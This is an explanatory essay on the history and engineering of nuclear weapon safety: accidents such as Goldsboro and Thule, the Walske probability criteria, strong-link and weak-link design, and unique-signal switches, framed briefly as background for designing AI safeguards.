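# Nuclear weapon surety: how weapons are built to fail safe and resist tampering, and what carries over to AI safeguards

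## What is nuclear weapon surety, and which accidents made it necessary?

Nuclear weapon surety is the branch of engineering that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating by accident or without authorization, while leaving it able to detonate when properly ordered. In the United States, Sandia National Laboratories does much of this work, designing the arming, firing and safety systems that surround the nuclear explosive. The work began before the term "surety" was in use. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001), an engineer who spent three decades in the field, traces the term to an Army officer and dates its adoption by the Department of Energy to 1984.

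*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) defines surety as the combination of safety, security and use control; the Defense Department also includes reliability. Safety means that a weapon does not produce a nuclear explosion spontaneously or in an accident. Security means that its owners keep physical possession of it. If security fails and an adversary gets hold of a weapon, use control, such as a coded lock, prevents them from setting off a nuclear explosion. Reliability is the probability that the weapon works in war.

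These aims conflict. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, calls this the "Always/Never" problem, because a weapon must always work when properly ordered and never go off otherwise. Every switch that engineers add to prevent an accidental detonation is one more part that can stick in wartime and leave a dud. In the late 1950s Sandia wanted to fit missile warheads with environmental sensing devices, which block arming until they sense the physical conditions of a real flight. The Army objected that another switch would hurt reliability. The Air Force took offence at the name "goofproofers", which Sandia's managers had given the devices. Officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

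Engineers divide the conditions a weapon may meet into two classes. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes normal environments as the expected conditions of storage, transport and operation, in which a weapon must remain fully reliable. Abnormal environments are unexpected conditions, such as a fuel fire, a lightning strike, a crash or a fall into water, in which the weapon no longer has to work but must stay safe. Engineers can therefore let the weapon break, as long as it fails safe. A system fails safe if, when something breaks, it ends up in a state that cannot cause the harm in question.

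Safety mechanisms guard against accidents, while security mechanisms guard against opponents who are trying to defeat them. Each may be an open switch in the same wiring, but Sandia used separate hardware and separate development groups for the two. Stevens gives timing as one reason. A safety switch should close as late as practicable, once the commitment to a target is irrevocable, whereas a use-control (security) switch should close as soon as the authorisation arrives, so that the force is ready. More fundamentally, engineers can at least try to estimate the probability of a fire or a short circuit, because neither adapts to the design that resists it, but a thief's chance of success depends on what the thief knows and tries. Stevens therefore treats use control as "threat-dependent", a matter of scenarios that can't be assigned meaningful probabilities. This also matters when applying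 these methods to AI systems, which may be able to learn how their own safeguards work.

### Weapons in parts and weapons in one piece

A nuclear weapon contains fissile material, the uranium or plutonium whose chain reaction releases the energy; chemical high explosive, which in most designs compresses the fissile material; and an arming and firing system, which readies the weapon and sets off the explosive. To produce a nuclear yield, the explosive must normally go off in a precisely timed pattern. A blow or fire that sets it off at one point will usually scatter the fissile material instead, which is why accident reports often describe detonations that were not nuclear. The firing system is the greater worry because it is designed to supply that timing, so an accident that operates it can produce the full nuclear explosion.

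For about the first decade, crews kept the fissile core, or capsule, in a separate container and inserted it only when preparing the weapon for use, usually in the aircraft on the way to the target. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until someone assembled it. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Stevens describes the protection as "absolute, not probabilistic", except against a deliberate, unauthorised human act. Even that required the military to obtain the capsule from its civilian custodian, an agent of the Atomic Energy Commission. Some later bombs used a motor to insert the capsule in flight, and Stevens claims only a high degree of safety for these.

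Wolfgang lists three drawbacks of this arrangement: the work of tracking the nuclear material, the radiation exposure of workers, and the impossibility of loading a capsule into a missile warhead in flight. As fear of a surprise attack grew, the services also wanted weapons they could use at once. In the second half of the 1950s the laboratories switched to sealed weapons, in which the factory permanently encloses the fissile material inside the explosive. These needed less maintenance, made better use of scarce fissile material and were always ready. But they also held every ingredient of a nuclear explosion in one case from the day they were made, so keeping a stored weapon from detonating now depended on its switches and wires.

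Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that commanders were confident a weapon would not detonate by accident. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that safety controls had reduced the risk to a "negligible factor", and later that year a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". The laboratories were less sure. A 1959 Sandia study, apparently by a young physicist named Carl Carlson, argued that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as weapons had to be ready for use.

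Early attempts to calculate the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion gave strange results. According to Weaver, one Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It therefore allowed a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion and one in 125 for an atomic bomb. A second study put the risk at one in ten million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage. For weapons on aircraft, it put the risk of an accidental explosion in any decade at one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 per cent for an atomic bomb.

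### Thirty-two accidents and no nuclear yield

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. "Accident" here covers the unauthorised launch, burning, or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon, radioactive contamination, theft, and loss, including bombs that crews jettisoned.

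Counts of nuclear weapon accidents vary by source. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the official count rose from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, and that it still omits four failed Thor missile launches at Johnston Island in 1962. Critics who reprinted the Defense Department's accident summaries as *U.S. Department of Defense Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980* called them incomplete, uneven and vague. The looser category of "incidents" is far larger. A 1970s study cited in the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

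Nobody disputes that none of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but this is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it sounds. Many of the early accidents involved bombs without their capsules. These bombs could not have produced a nuclear yield, so the accidents did not test the switches. The number of accidents is also small. Even if each had carried a one-in-fifty chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still be about a 50% chance of seeing none in 32 accidents. The individual cases are more informative than the total, because investigators could recover the parts and find out which safeguards had worked.

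### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air in case of attack. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell out as it broke up. One fell freely and broke apart on impact. A part containing uranium went so deep into waterlogged farmland that the Air Force gave up digging at 50 feet and bought an easement over the land.

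The other bomb came down under its parachute, almost undamaged. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review on what happened inside it. The twisting bomb bay pulled out a pin that only a deliberate tug from the cockpit should have removed. The fall from the aircraft then turned on the bomb's internal power. Pressure-sensitive switches detected the descent, the parachute opened, a timer ran, batteries came on, and when the bomb struck the ground it delivered a firing signal. The ready/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, blocked the signal because it was still set to "safe".

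Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in an October 1969 memo partly titled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". The Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported his reasoning after the memo was declassified. Jones counted four safety mechanisms. One had no effect in the air and the aircraft's breakup had defeated two more, so only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" prevented a catastrophe. He judged the Mark 39 unfit for airborne alert because a bomber that breaks up is likely to release its bombs almost as it would in a normal drop.

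He had reason to distrust the last switch, because Sandia's engineers mention some thirty incidents of a ready/safe switch operating inadvertently in an internal film that Wellerstein quotes. Stevens describes a 1962 case in which four bombs came off alert at an overseas base with their switches in the armed position. Paul Souder, a Sandia engineer, spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut inside a junction box in the aircraft. The nut had connected an obsolete radar-heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the crew's controls.

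Maggelet (2013) takes the opposing view in *Goldsboro 19 Steps Away from Detonation*, answering "Not at all" to the question of how close the bomb came to a nuclear explosion. He argues that two crew members in separate positions had to complete at least nineteen checklist steps before they could arm and drop a bomb. The bomb's own batteries could not turn the ready/safe switch, and two other safety switches also blocked the current. In the roughly three dozen incidents where such a switch did move by itself, the firing circuit never charged.

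Part of this disagreement is about which bomb is meant. Maggelet concentrates on the one that broke up, and the evidence supports him there. Its high-voltage battery never came on, and although the impact turned the switch's indicator to "armed", it also wrecked the contacts. The National Security Archive at first mistook this bomb for the near miss and corrected the error two days later.

The evidence favours Jones on the bomb under the parachute. According to two Sandia reports from February 1961, which the Archive republished much more fully in 2022, this weapon went through its normal arming sequence and the switch at "safe" prevented detonation. The nineteen steps are irrelevant because they show how hard it was for a crew to arm the bomb on purpose, and in 1962 a loose nut armed four switches with no crew involved. Jones thought it credible that a short circuit could have reached the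 arming line as the aircraft broke up at Goldsboro, but, as a reader commenting on Maggelet's article observes, he did not estimate how likely that was. The accident removed most of the barriers that the designers had counted on, and the switch that prevented detonation was of a type with a record of moving by itself. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told a meeting in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion.

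Several devices had worked exactly as designed. A falling bomb passes through much the same pressures and accelerations whether a crew released it or the aircraft broke up, so switches that sensed those conditions helped to arm the weapon. The weapon needed another way to distinguish an intended release from an accidental one. When the bomber crashed, a modification to remove the lanyards that pulled the pins was already in progress, and the Air Force took this type of bomb off alert until it had made the change. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that such fixes reached the weapons promptly.

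### Bunker Hill to Damascus, 1964 to 1980

On 8 December 1964 a B-58 bomber was taxiing over ice at Bunker Hill Air Force Base, Indiana, when the jet blast of the aircraft ahead helped push it off the taxiway. It struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire, and parts of its five nuclear weapons burned. The contamination stayed close to the wreck, and the accident never became famous. Engineers took notice because weapons chilled by winter weather had gone straight into an intense fire, a combination that, Wolfgang notes, the designers had not anticipated. They had modeled one hazard at a time. After that, Donnell writes, the rule was that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in one accident, and designers should assume that they come together or in the worst possible order. No one can list every such sequence, so designers could no longer rely on a list of anticipated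 accidents to make weapons safe.

The accidents at Palomares and Thule caused a different harm, radioactive contamination. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, in Spain. Searchers found one of the B-52's four bombs on the ground and raised another from the sea in April. The other two hit the ground hard enough to set off their high explosive, which scattered radioactive material. The United States shipped home some 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. Fire destroyed all four of its bombs, and crews spent four months removing 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris.

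Neither accident produced any nuclear yield, so the weapons had stayed safe in the narrow sense of not causing a nuclear detonation. But Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had already warned in 1958 that an explosion in a crashed sealed weapon would spread plutonium and might force an evacuation. Stevens lists preventing plutonium dispersal as a separate concern from preventing nuclear detonation.

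The Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 over Thule's missile-warning station so that the crew could report if an attack disabled it. A nuclear accident there could have destroyed both the station and the bomber, and looked to commanders very much like an attack. The 1959 Sandia study had already warned that someone might mistake an accident for "the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

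Accidents continued after the bombers were grounded. On 19 September 1980, during routine maintenance in a missile silo at Damascus, Arkansas, an Air Force repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about seventy feet, bounced, and hit the Titan II missile, causing a pressurised fuel tank to leak. More than eight hours later, the fuel vapour exploded and threw the missile out through the silo door, killing one person. The warhead was found intact, and there was no contamination.

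The Damascus accident is the last on the official list, but smaller mishaps have continued. Weaver reports that in 2008 a maintenance crew entered a Minuteman III silo to look into a faulty sensor and found that a fire had destroyed the missile's cables five days earlier without anyone knowing.

### Charred insulation and melted solder

The confidence of the early years was based on real engineering. According to Plummer and Greenwood, designers in the 1950s used an air gap to keep firing signals away from the critical parts, spaced circuits widely and ran important cables separately. Analysts then calculated the probability of an accidental detonation. They used computer models, large tables of how parts were expected to respond to each environment, and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

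These calculations depended on beliefs about how damaged parts behave. Analysts assumed that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud, and that soldered joints would melt in a fire and leave the circuit open, and therefore dead. Plummer and Greenwood call this reliance on damage a "fatal flaw" because some of the assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit might fail to disable the weapon and instead lead to further faults that no one could predict. The analysts were relying for safety on charred insulation and melted solder, which no one had designed for that purpose.

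More elaborate models could not fix this. If an analyst assumes that a burnt joint is certain to be open, the calculation leaves out every route to detonation that needs the joint closed. The computer then returns a very low probability because of that assumption.

In the late 1960s Sandia set up a weapon safety department, whose engineers settled the question by testing components in fires and other abnormal environments. Weaver writes that the results shocked even them. Circuit boards melted and shorted to other places. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. A mechanical blow or a stray signal could force a switch closed. In a fire, ordinary aircraft current, the same supply that drove the old safety switches, could reach a switch's terminals relatively easily. The department mounted the charred parts on display boards and showed them to Sandia's managers and visiting defence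 officials.

In 1974 a Sandia vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed retirement or modification. Some officials who sat through the "Burned-Board Briefing" took it as a challenge to their management of the stockpile and, Stevens recalled, "reacted so angrily" that their comments "defied reason". A formal review in the mid-1970s found that for certain accident conditions nobody could predict the point at which a weapon would detonate, or even show how unsafe it was. Senior officials concluded that, since no accidental detonation had happened, further studies and gradual improvement would be enough. The burnt boards had already discredited this argument from the clean record, because past accidents had ended without a detonation for reasons that engineers could not count on to recur.

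### The Walske criteria

In the 1960s, the agencies did not agree on how to measure the risk of an accidental nuclear yield, and they needed to before the hardware could improve. Weaver explains that some calculated the probability of a yield assuming an accident had occurred. Others multiplied that by the probability of the accident itself, which could make a weapon look safer merely because aircraft seldom crash. A figure might also refer to one weapon or all of them, over a year or a lifetime. Stevens cites a review that found requirements for the earliest sealed weapons ranging from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000.

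Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, fixed the terms in a letter of 14 March 1968, less than two months after Thule. The Walske criteria set two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation:

- in normal environments, one in a billion per weapon lifetime;
- in abnormal environments, one in a million per accident or exposure.

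Under a companion rule, if the explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT must stay below one in a million.

The second limit is conditional on a crash or fire, so designers can't count good flying or careful maintenance toward meeting it and must make the weapon itself safe. It is also very strict. If each of the 32 accidents had exposed one sealed weapon that only just met the standard, the probability of even one nuclear detonation would have been about one in 31,000.

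Both limits apply only until the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which must come before the final steps of arming and firing. They cover malfunctions that occur without any input except specified ones, such as routine monitoring. They do not cover someone who can send the right signal, so they are safety requirements in the strict sense and set no number for security.

Essentially the same limits remain in force. Sandia's safety group concluded that the methods available at the time could not show whether a weapon met them, because too few weapons had been in accidents and the range of possible accidents was too wide. The group proposed designing parts whose behaviour in a fire engineers could predict, instead of guessing how ordinary parts would behave.

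## How do strong links and weak links make a weapon fail safe?

According to Weaver, Sandia's engineers had a new safety plan called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety within two years of the tests on burnt components. It combines three principles. Isolation keeps energy that could cause a detonation away from the parts needed for detonation. Incompatibility makes the signals and energy that operate the weapon unlike anything an accident is likely to produce. Inoperability means that in a severe accident, some essential part permanently stops working before the isolation fails.

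### A barrier, a switch and a part that melts

None of these principles is enough alone. Designers begin by enclosing the essential parts in an exclusion region, a compartment whose walls keep out electrical energy and, where necessary, heat and mechanical shock. They must stop any energy that could cause a nuclear yield above the four-pound threshold of the one-point rule. Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe, but it would also make the weapon useless, because some energy has to enter the region before the weapon can fire.

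The barrier therefore needs a way to let energy through on command. A strong link is a rugged switch that does this and otherwise forms part of the barrier. It has to withstand vibration, shock, fire and stray electromagnetic fields, since a weak switch would defeat the purpose of a strong barrier. Weaver adds that if damage does destroy a strong link, it should fail in its safe position.

A strong link responds only to a unique signal, a fixed sequence of events that is very unlikely to arise by accident. Even a tough switch is not much help if ordinary aircraft power can operate it, as it could the old ready/safe switches. Marcus Craig, a Sandia manager interviewed in Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, compares the firing system to a vault. The vault's doors are shutters inside the weapon, and each opens only on its own signal.

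Incompatibility applies to the energy as well as to the signal. Wolfgang's example is 440-volt, three-phase power, which designers avoid because it is a common commercial supply. Donnell points out that every real barrier leaks a little, so designers must work out how much leakage the parts inside can tolerate. If those parts respond only to an unusual form of energy, a small leak of ordinary current does no harm.

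At some level of heat or force, though, the barrier melts or ruptures. Fires of jet fuel or rocket propellant are among the most common accidents, and Weaver writes that even the most exotic alloys may weaken in them. The last principle, inoperability, deals with this. Designers take a part that the weapon cannot detonate without, called a weak link, and make it fail under fairly low stress. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the electrical energy for the detonators, built with a material that melts early in a fire. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a ceiling sprinkler, which has to break long before the steel head around it starts to melt.

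Wolfgang calls isolation "the first among equals" because the other two principles support it. Jeffrey Brewer, another Sandia engineer, starts elsewhere. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, sets out four steps:

1. Make the weapon unresponsive to everything except the intended sequence of energy and signals.
2. Isolate any part that could still respond to something else.
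3. Where the isolation would also keep out the intended energy, fit a strong link.
4. Where any of these protections could fail, add a weak link that disables the weapon first.

The hardware is much the same either way. Brewer's order has the advantage of showing how much isolation a weapon needs, because a part that stray energy could not set off needs no barrier against it.

### Assured safety

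Sandia calls the combined result assured safety. Donnell defines it as keeping energy that could set off the weapon isolated from the critical parts until after the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable. In an accident, the barrier therefore only has to last longer than the weak link.

The failure must be irreversible because a part that stopped working when hot might recover as it cooled. By then the fire might have destroyed the barrier, leaving the weapon operable and unprotected. Brewer allows features that disable a weapon reversibly, such as one that must operate before the weapon can work, but not as the last protection. His fourth step calls for permanent failure.

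Assured safety covers only nuclear detonation through the firing system. If a crash sets off the explosive directly, as at Palomares, the links cannot prevent the explosion or the scattering of plutonium.

### Three cases: storage, a power line and a fire

Wolfgang shows how the parts work together in an imaginary warhead. Signals from the missile must pass a simple on/off safety switch and then two strong links, which he draws as a combination lock and a padlock. Each of the three switches has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening when it should not. Behind them is the weak link, drawn as an ice cream bar, which must be intact for the warhead to fire.

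During normal storage, handling and transport, the switches keep the warhead safe. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three open by mistake is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, which is the Walske limit for normal environments. The weak link adds nothing to safety in these conditions, but it has to stay intact because the weapon must also be fully reliable. In an authorised launch, the signals open each switch in turn, and the warhead can arm and fire.

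In the second case, the warhead is in a transport accident and touches a fallen power line. Wolfgang assumes that the accident has damaged the first switch and that current gets past it. The two strong links still block the current, and the chance that both fail is one in a million, exactly the limit for abnormal environments. Nothing has heated the weak link, so the warhead could still detonate, and only the two strong links prevent it.

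The third case adds a fuel fire to the power line. The strong links hold at first, as before. As the fire continues, they get so hot that engineers can no longer vouch for them, and Wolfgang describes their protection from then on as unknown but lower. If the warhead had only strong links, nobody could claim that it still met the limit. But the weak link melts long before this point, so the warhead cannot fire even if the strong links fail.

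The strong links and the weak link protect the warhead at different stages of a fire. Both are needed because the weak link gives no protection until the heat reaches it, and the strong links become unreliable if the heat lasts too long. The third case is so demanding because the fire damages the switches while the power line supplies the current they are meant to block. After Bunker Hill, designers had to assume that this kind of accident could happen.

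### The race between the links

Wolfgang calls the third case a "thermal race" and asks which would melt faster in a fire, a steel combination lock or an ice cream bar. In an illustration from Donnell's slides, the weak link fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and the strong link at 1,100°F (about 590°C).

The weak link must fail before the strong link does, and a wide gap between their failure temperatures does not guarantee this. A fire against one side of a weapon can heat a strong link there while a weak link elsewhere is still cool. Plummer and Greenwood therefore want the two placed together, so that both are exposed to the same heat. In the first generation of strong links, the weak-link capacitor was not always close by, and they acknowledge that a local hot spot could have damaged a strong link first.

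The race can be expressed as a probability. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*, calculate the chance that the strong links fail before the weak links have disabled the system. In the simplest case there is one of each. Let *W*(*t*) be the probability that the weak link has failed by time *t*, and *S*(*t*) the same for the strong link. If the two failure times are independent, the probability that the strong link fails first is

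*P* = ∫ [1 − *W*(*t*)] d*S*(*t*)

Here d*S*(*t*) is the chance that the strong link fails in a brief interval around time *t*, and 1 − *W*(*t*) is the chance that the weak link is still working then. The integral sums their product over the whole accident. To find *W* and *S*, Helton and colleagues compare the changing temperature or pressure at each link with the level at which that link fails, and treat both values as uncertain.

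They also work out, as a test problem with a known answer, what happens if every link has the same distribution of failure times. Wolfgang's warhead has two strong links and one weak link. If all three were equally likely to fail at any given time, each would have the same chance of failing last, so the chance that both strong links failed before the weak link would be one in three. The chance that at least one of them did so would be two in three. By the same formula, designers would need more than 1,400 identical weak links to reduce the chance of both strong links failing before any weak link to one in a million. Assurance comes instead from making the strong and weak links so different that their failure times hardly overlap. *Margins associated with loss of assured safety*, a later paper by Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, measures this separation directly by subtracting the weak links'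 failure time from the strong links' failure time.

If the strong links fail before the weak links do, engineers no longer have grounds for saying that a detonation can't happen. The weapon still may not detonate, because a failed strong link may still block current, and there may be no suitable current to pass through it. Helton and colleagues also remark that "failure" is an odd word to use for a weak link, since its designers want it to fail in an accident.

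A weak link helps only if the accident destroys it. Weaver writes that a weapon typically has at least a thermal weak link, and that the approach encourages adding others, such as parts that fail under impact or crushing. If an accident breaks none of them, because it is too mild or of the wrong kind, the strong links have to hold by themselves, as in the power-line case. Donnell cautions in the slides that a very severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous one. An intense fire quickly turns a weapon into a dud, but a lesser accident may leave it working with some of its safeguards damaged.

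### Why designers rely on melting points

The analysts of the 1950s had also expected fire to disable a weapon, by melting its solder. A weak link relies on the same general effect, but it is more trustworthy because engineers design the failure. They choose a material with a known melting point, build it into a part that every detonation requires, and can then test whether the part stays inoperable after it has melted.

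Donnell requires weak links to work by "first principles", meaning inherent properties of a material such as its melting temperature, electrical conductivity or tensile strength. These properties do not depend on how the accident began or on whether a crew followed its checklist. He uses "predictable" strictly, to mean that engineers can identify the property they are relying on, analyse it, test it, control it in production and verify it in the finished part.

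The same reasoning leads designers to prefer passive safeguards. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, compares an air bag with a wall. An air bag is active because something must trigger it in the crash, while a wall is passive because it is already in its safe state. A strong link is like the wall because it is shut before the accident starts. A weak link is less purely passive because it has to melt, but the heat that threatens the barrier also melts the link, so it needs no sensor or trigger that could fail. Brewer ranks inherent safety first and passive safety second, but would accept an active feature if the physics behind it were solid enough.

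Strong links are mechanical for similar reasons. According to Sandia Lab News, mechanical parts are highly predictable in an accident. British practice shows the same preference. In *Chasing the Black Swan* (2023), Malcolm Jones of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs Britain's warheads, ranks lines of defence. He puts those based on laws of physics or chemistry at the top and those based on people following procedures at the bottom. He also wants the main safety argument kept separate from microelectronics and software.

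Donnell asks for at least three safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones, but otherwise wants as few critical features as possible. Jones explains that each extra safeguard makes the weapon more complicated, creates more paths by which one fault can lead to another, and makes it harder to show that the safeguards are really independent. Even a few features leave a lot to check. The electrical strong link for one submarine-launched warhead has 250 pieces, and people assemble it by hand, sometimes with tweezers and a microscope.

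### A theme instead of a list of accidents

Before choosing the hardware, designers write a safety theme, a short statement of what they will isolate, make incompatible and make inoperable. They judge the weapon against this theme rather than a list of possible accidents, because Bunker Hill had shown that such a list could never be complete.

A safety theme works without a catalogue of possible accidents because it depends on the order in which parts fail. Engineers need to know which part fails first as the temperature rises, but not what started the fire. They also do not have to trace how the wires in a wrecked aircraft might touch, because, as Plummer and Greenwood explain, the design must stay safe even when premature signals reach the entrance to the exclusion region. In Wolfgang's view, a weapon built this way may stay safe in accidents that its engineers never imagined.

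Without a list of accidents, designers need another way to check that they have not missed anything. Brewer's method is to work from the inside out. The engineer starts with the smallest group of parts that could be dangerous and asks which kinds of energy could set it off, and by what path. The engineer then repeats the question after adding each part until the weapon is complete. This also covers the safety of partial assemblies, which matters because workers take weapons apart for maintenance and a crash may tear pieces off.

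It is debatable how much safety a theme can guarantee. Weaver's claim that a properly built weapon meets the Walske limits in any type of accident is too strong, because it depends on assumptions about how fast and how evenly a fire heats the links, and these could be wrong. Brewer's aim of making as few assumptions as possible about the accident is more defensible because it allows for some. Donnell concedes that some aspects of any design fall short of the perfection that "assured safety" implies.

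### What the protection costs

The first obstacle was a lack of space. When Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998, the oldest American weapons still had no strong links of this kind, and their firing systems had no room for them. Sandia was trying to shrink the parts, partly with techniques from microchip manufacturing. Designers of newer weapons often lacked room for the ideal arrangement, in which each strong link has its own separate weak link so that one mistake cannot undermine both.

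Strong links and weak links may also make the weapon less reliable. They add switches and a deliberately fragile part, which may have to last thirty years in the stockpile. That part's failure point must be above anything the weapon will meet in normal service but far below that of the strong links. If designers set it too low, otherwise harmless heat could disable the weapon, and setting it too high removes the margin by which the weak link fails first. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Design Safety*, designers weigh safety features against performance, and not every type of warhead has every feature, although all of them meet the safety criteria.

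Cost and reluctance delayed the change more than engineering problems did. Weaver reports that almost every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed alteration to meet the new standard, and that neither the Defense Department nor the laboratories wanted to pay for such drastic work. They mostly added the links as new weapons replaced old ones. In 1990, about two decades after engineers first recommended the links, only half the stockpile had them.

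The last drawback is that a warhead whose weak link has melted will no longer work, even if the fire did little other damage and the country is at war. The owners accept this because the military does not require a weapon to work after an accident, and because a country with thousands of warheads can do without one. They might decide differently if they had only one weapon and could not replace it.

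### A safe state that damage can reach

The method works only if a safe state exists, designers know in advance what it is, and breaking something can produce it. Nuclear weapons meet these conditions. Their safe state is being unable to detonate, and because a detonation needs many parts to work together with precise timing, destroying one essential part is enough to prevent it. The weapon then stays safe from accidental firing without power, repair or supervision.

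Sandia's engineers believe that the approach has wider uses. *A thematic approach to system safety* describes a process, based on the weapon work, for making other systems inherently safer, and Donnell's slides apply the idea of assured safety to nuclear reactors, hydroelectric dams and electrical grids. These systems are harder to make safe. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still has to be cooled. A dam that breaks releases the water behind it. A grid that switches itself off protects its transformers but leaves hospitals without mains power. Designers can still use barriers and parts that fail early, but they first have to decide which state counts as safe, and they may need other equipment to keep working to hold the system in that state.

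## How does a weapon tell an intended use from an accident?

A strong link opens only on its unique signal, so its protection depends on how unlikely an accident is to produce that signal. The Goldsboro accident had shown that a lost bomb senses much the same conditions as one that a crew releases, so a fall from an aircraft is not enough by itself to indicate intended use.

Designers require two kinds of evidence before a weapon can arm. One is evidence of human intent, a deliberate action that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. The other is evidence that the weapon is really being delivered, which an environmental sensing device checks by measuring conditions such as acceleration. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes a separate safety subsystem for each, with its own strong link and signal. In an "intent" subsystem,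 the operator enters the signal directly. In a "trajectory" subsystem, the operator's action starts a flight, and the flight conditions cause the weapon's equipment to generate or release the signal.

### A one-way maze

Spray and Cooper compare the unique signal to a maze with 24 forks and no way back. At each fork, one path leads onward and the other leads to a dead end. A single wrong turn locks the strong link in a safe condition.

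The strong link opens after a series of 24 turns, called events, in a set order, called the pattern. Each event is either A or B, so there are 2²⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, and only one opens the strong link. Designers typically build the pattern into steel teeth inside the device. If an input counts as neither A nor B, the strong link stays where it is until the next input.

An A might be a short electrical pulse and a B a long one, or they might be a push and a pull on a stiff cable. Designers don't try to stop an accident from producing individual As and Bs, and rely entirely on the order. In the early 1970s, Sandia's engineers had first considered choosing an electrical waveform that no equipment had ever used and publishing a warning against using it. They gave up this "forbidden format" because they could not find a pattern that no designer would ever want. They would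 also have had to prove that nothing in the weapon system could produce it in a fire.

Locking up after one error matters because an electrical fault can last for weeks. The first strong link had a reset because some early delivery systems needed a way to reverse the operation after a crew had committed to it. The reset also meant that a fault could cause repeated attempts to operate the switch. The designers assumed that a fault present when the weapon was loaded might keep operating the switch, as fast as it could move, for 30 days, so they gave it a pattern of 47 events. A strong link that locks up permanently allows only one attempt, so 24 events are enough.

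### Unknown does not mean random

Spray and Cooper's central argument is that no one is justified in assuming an accident would produce As and Bs like the tosses of a fair coin. If it did, every pattern of 24 events would have the same chance of appearing, about 6 in 100 million, and designers could pick any of them.

"Random" here means that all outcomes are equally likely and independent of one another. But a weapon's design makes some responses to an accident more likely than others. The response depends on which wires run side by side in a cable, what the parts are made of, how the circuit boards are laid out and how the software works. A live wire might swing back and forth between two others and produce A, B, A, B. Many natural processes also tend to continue once they have begun, which would produce a long string of As.

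Engineers could in principle identify these tendencies, but they would have to design, analyse and test every part of the weapon system for its behaviour in every kind of accident, and repeat much of that work after each modification. Spray and Cooper consider this prohibitively expensive and call the tendencies "unknown and unknowable", though they insist that the tendencies are not random.

People often confuse the two ideas. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002) illustrates this with two coins that someone has bent in an unknown way. An analyst who assumes that every possible bias is equally likely, and that the bias of one coin is unrelated to the bias of the other, will calculate that the chance of two heads is, on average, exactly one in four. But nothing known about the coins supports either assumption, and both might be bent so badly that they always land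 heads.

Designers can't make an accident behave randomly, but they can look for a pattern that a biased source is less likely to produce than a fair coin is. Random input then becomes the worst case, which they achieve, in Spray and Cooper's words, "through design, not through assumptions".

### Why the pattern has as many As as Bs

Suppose that a damaged circuit produces A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*, that *p* stays the same throughout, and that no event affects any other. The chance that it produces one particular pattern of 12 As and 12 Bs is

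*P* = *p*¹²(1 − *p*)¹² = [*p*(1 − *p*)]¹²

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* = 0.5, where it equals one quarter. *P* therefore cannot exceed (1/4)¹², or about 6 in 100 million, and engineers can rely on this limit without knowing *p*. If the circuit is biased towards A, the twelve As become more likely, but the twelve Bs become less likely by a larger factor. At *p* = 0.7 the chance falls to about 7 in a billion, and at *p* = 0.9 to about 3 in ten trillion. A bias towards B has the same effect.

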